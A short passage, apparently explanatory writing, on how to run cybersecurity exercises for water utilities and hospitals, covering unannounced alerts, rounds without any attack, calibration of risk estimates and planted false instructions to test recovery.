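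The organisers then send the developer's warning without notice. Howard Hughes of the security firm LRQA told ITPro that most plans for handling software flaws assume some advance notice, and the PHP flaws came with almost none. Half of the rounds should contain no attack, because otherwise a team that disconnects every time would appear to make no mistakes. In some rounds, two of the alerts should come from the same mistaken source, to test whether anyone asks where they came from.

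Each manager writes down q, L and C before deciding. Over many rounds, after adjusting for the unusually high share of attacks in an exercise, about one in ten threats that managers rate at 10 per cent should turn out to be real. The organisers also time how long the warning takes to reach the neighbouring country and measure how much water the company delivers while isolated.

They test reconnection by planting false and duplicate instructions in the queues. Twenty planted instructions would be too few, because staff who caught all twenty might still miss as many as 15 per cent in a real recovery.

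Eurasia Review argues that the results should show where failure is unavoidable, rather than give every participant a passing grade. If the hospital finds it can manage only eight hours without its neighbour's login service, the two countries can add that limit to C before the next real alert.
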